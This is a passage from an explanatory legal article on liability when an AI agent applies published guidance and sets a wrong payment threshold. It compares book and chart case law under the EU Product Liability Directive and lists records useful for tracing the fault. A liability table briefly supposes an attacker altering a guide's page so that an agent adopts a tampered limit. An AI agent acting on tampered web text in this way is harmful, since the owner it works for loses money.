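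European case law supports the opposite conclusion. In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice of the EU considered an Austrian newspaper column about treating rheumatic pain with grated horseradish. A reader had a toxic reaction after following the column's mistaken advice to leave the horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the advice was a service and not a characteristic of the printed paper. The mistake resembles the one in the invoice guide, where a single wrong number makes otherwise ordinary advice harmful. *Krone* applied the 1985 rules, but the new Directive's statement about information leads to the same result.

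In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A US federal appeals court held that strict product liability doesn't cover the ideas in a book. It also rejected their negligence claim because a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts.

However, courts have treated aeronautical charts as products. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), the same appeals court upheld a finding that a landing chart for Las Vegas was defective. Its two views of the approach looked as though they shared a scale but didn't. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the court upheld Jeppesen's liability even though the company had accurately charted a landing procedure that the US government had designed badly. The *Winter* court explained the difference by comparing a chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book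 about how to use one. It added that software might also be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

#### The case for a chart

Guidance for agents is like an aeronautical chart in that its publisher expects the reader to act on it directly, often without a person checking the figures. AgentRisk's sample code works this way. Mavračić argues that a policy file is an integral part of the deployed agent, because two agents with the same model but different files behave differently. On that view, a wrong limit in the file is a fault in the agent, just as a wrong altitude is a fault in the chart.

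If a court applied *Brocklesby* to anyone who converts other people's advice into rules for agents, a service that turned a mistaken safety report into a machine-readable limit couldn't avoid liability by showing that it had copied the report correctly.

The Directive counts a "digital manufacturing file", such as a design for a 3D printer, as a product because it controls machinery automatically. A claimant could argue that a threshold that automatically controls payments should also count as a product.

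#### The case for a book

The comparison with manufacturing files has a weakness, because their definition covers only files needed to produce a tangible item. Lawmakers considered files that control machines and chose a narrow exception. A payment threshold doesn't produce an object, so it still counts as information.

Prose guidance also leaves the agent a choice. An agent following the sentence "require approval for large payments" could set the threshold anywhere between $100 and $10,000, so it seems odd to call the sentence defective when one agent picks the wrong figure. This argument isn't decisive, since pilots use judgement too and courts still treated their charts as products. But the sentence doesn't specify an amount the way a chart specifies an exact altitude.

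Free speech is another concern. The *Winter* court feared that strict liability would discourage people from publishing ideas. Someone who writes an essay about payment fraud can't know that a stranger will tell an agent to apply it. If that use made the essay a product, many people with useful advice would stop publishing it.

#### How a court might decide

The form of the guidance probably matters more than whether an agent reads it. An essay or a prose checklist is close to the mushroom encyclopedia. A script inside a skill is software, and a court could treat it as a product even if the surrounding instructions aren't one. The hard cases are in between, such as a settings file that contains "approval threshold: 10,000" and that the payment software reads directly. The software applies that number without interpreting it, so the file works much like a chart. CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update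 was also configuration data, and it would be strange if liability for the crashes depended on that label.

No court appears to have ruled on a guide that an agent applied to itself. The nearest American decision may be *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app go ahead for alleged defects in the app's design, but not for the ideas or expressions in it. That was an early ruling, not a final judgment. In Europe, Kosmo's *Schluss mit dem 500-Euro-Selbstbehalt* explains that under Austria's draft law, a claim requires a safety defect that causes damage of a kind the law covers, so a wrong answer from a chatbot isn't enough.

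### Who pays for the $9,500

The debate about books and charts doesn't change the outcome for the invoice firm. The Directive compensates only natural persons (people, not companies), and only for death or injury, damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for work. It also doesn't impose liability for "pure economic loss", which means losing money without any injury or damage to property. If the firm is a company, it can't claim under the Directive. If the owner trades under her own name, she is a natural person, but she still can't claim because she has lost only money. Most American states also exclude purely financial losses from strict product liability, and the chart cases don't help the firm because they arose from plane crashes, which involved physical harm.

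The rules would help someone with a different loss. Suppose a man has his home computer's agent follow a guide to freeing up disk space, and the agent deletes family photographs he hadn't backed up. He could claim the recovery costs from the agent's manufacturer if he could show that the agent was defective. If the agent had sent his photographs to a stranger, he would need to use data protection law, because the Directive distinguishes leaking data from destroying it and doesn't cover leaks.

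The owner therefore has to rely on a claim in contract, negligence or something similar, depending on what went wrong. Whoever sent the false invoice owes her the money in every case, but may be impossible to find.

| What went wrong | Possible claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher mistyped the threshold | Negligence, against the publisher | No contract, and doubt that a publisher owes a duty to unknown readers |
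| An attacker altered the page | Negligence, against a host with poor security | Proving that the host was careless and owed her a duty |
| The agent misread a sound guide | Breach of contract, against the agent's seller | "As is" terms or a cap on damages |
| The payment software ignored a correct setting | Breach of contract, against its vendor | The same |
| The owner approved $10,000 | Any of these, if the facts fit | Her own share of the fault |

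The prospects in the first row are slightly better than *Winter* suggests. Putnam neither wrote nor edited the mushroom encyclopedia, but publishers of security guides often write them as well. A court could find that an author who promises a setting is safe owes more care than a company that only distributes the book.

The last row could apply even if she barely looked at the request, although people often approve such requests out of habit. The other side would argue that she had a chance to stop the change.

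A consultant paid to recommend a threshold would have had a contract with the owner and probably a duty to take reasonable care. A guide can be free partly because nobody takes on that duty. Insurance may be a more practical protection than a lawsuit. Reed Smith advises companies to check their technology and cyber policies before the new rules apply. The owner should ask her insurer whether the policy covers a payment that an agent made under a limit it had set for itself.

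### The records needed to trace the cause

All these claims depend on showing where the $10,000 came from. By the time the owner discovers the loss, the web page may have changed and the agent's session will be gone, so she needs records from before the loss.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| A full copy of the text, with its address and the time of the fetch | Whether the guide contained the $10,000 |
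| The version number, hash and any signature | Whether the publisher issued that text |
| The owner's exact request | How much she asked the agent to change |
| The versions of the model and the harness | Whether a known flaw could explain the change |
| Each setting's old and new value, and the passage behind the change | Whether the agent misread the guide |
| Who approved the change, when, and what the request showed | Whether a person could have noticed the mistake |
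| The payments made under the setting | The size of the loss |

If the publisher's archive has $100 in that version of the guide and the firm's saved copy has $10,000, somebody altered the text on its way to the agent. If both copies have $100, the agent or its harness made the mistake. If both have $10,000, the publisher did. A hash alone wouldn't show which number changed, so the firm has to keep the text itself.

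The agent's explanation of its choice is weaker evidence. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. IMDA also recommends keeping logs that nobody can delete. For the invoice firm, this means at least storing them where the agent cannot write.

Mavračić's Policy Cards could hold part of this record. Each card must have an owner, a version and a creation date, and it can include the date of its last review. The card also sets how many days logs must be kept, but the format only requires this to be at least one day and no shorter than the interval between reviews, so a card with monthly reviews could pass with logs kept for one month.

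That is too short for a legal claim, and even the six months in the AI Act can be. If an agent sets a bad threshold in January and the false invoice arrives in September, logs kept for six months will no longer include January. Under the Directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but usually no later than ten years after the product reached the market. A firm that can't keep everything for that long could keep the history of its settings and the saved guides, and delete the bulkier logs of routine work sooner.

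Good records can also make up for a claimant's lack of access to the other side's systems. Under the Directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence if the claimant presents a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When a case is too technical to prove in full, the claimant may only need to show that a defect was likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can also ask for the claimant's records, so the man who lost his photographs should expect questions about what he told the agent to do.

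Germany's law goes further and lets courts order third parties to disclose evidence, including suppliers and providers of software or services. A court might use this power to obtain a hosting service's record of the text it delivered on a certain day. However, A&O Shearman notes that third parties can refuse to protect their trade secrets, and that the court doesn't presume a defect if they do. These powers apply only in product liability cases, so the invoice firm couldn't use them to recover its $9,500. It would have to rely on ordinary court procedure and the copies it had saved.
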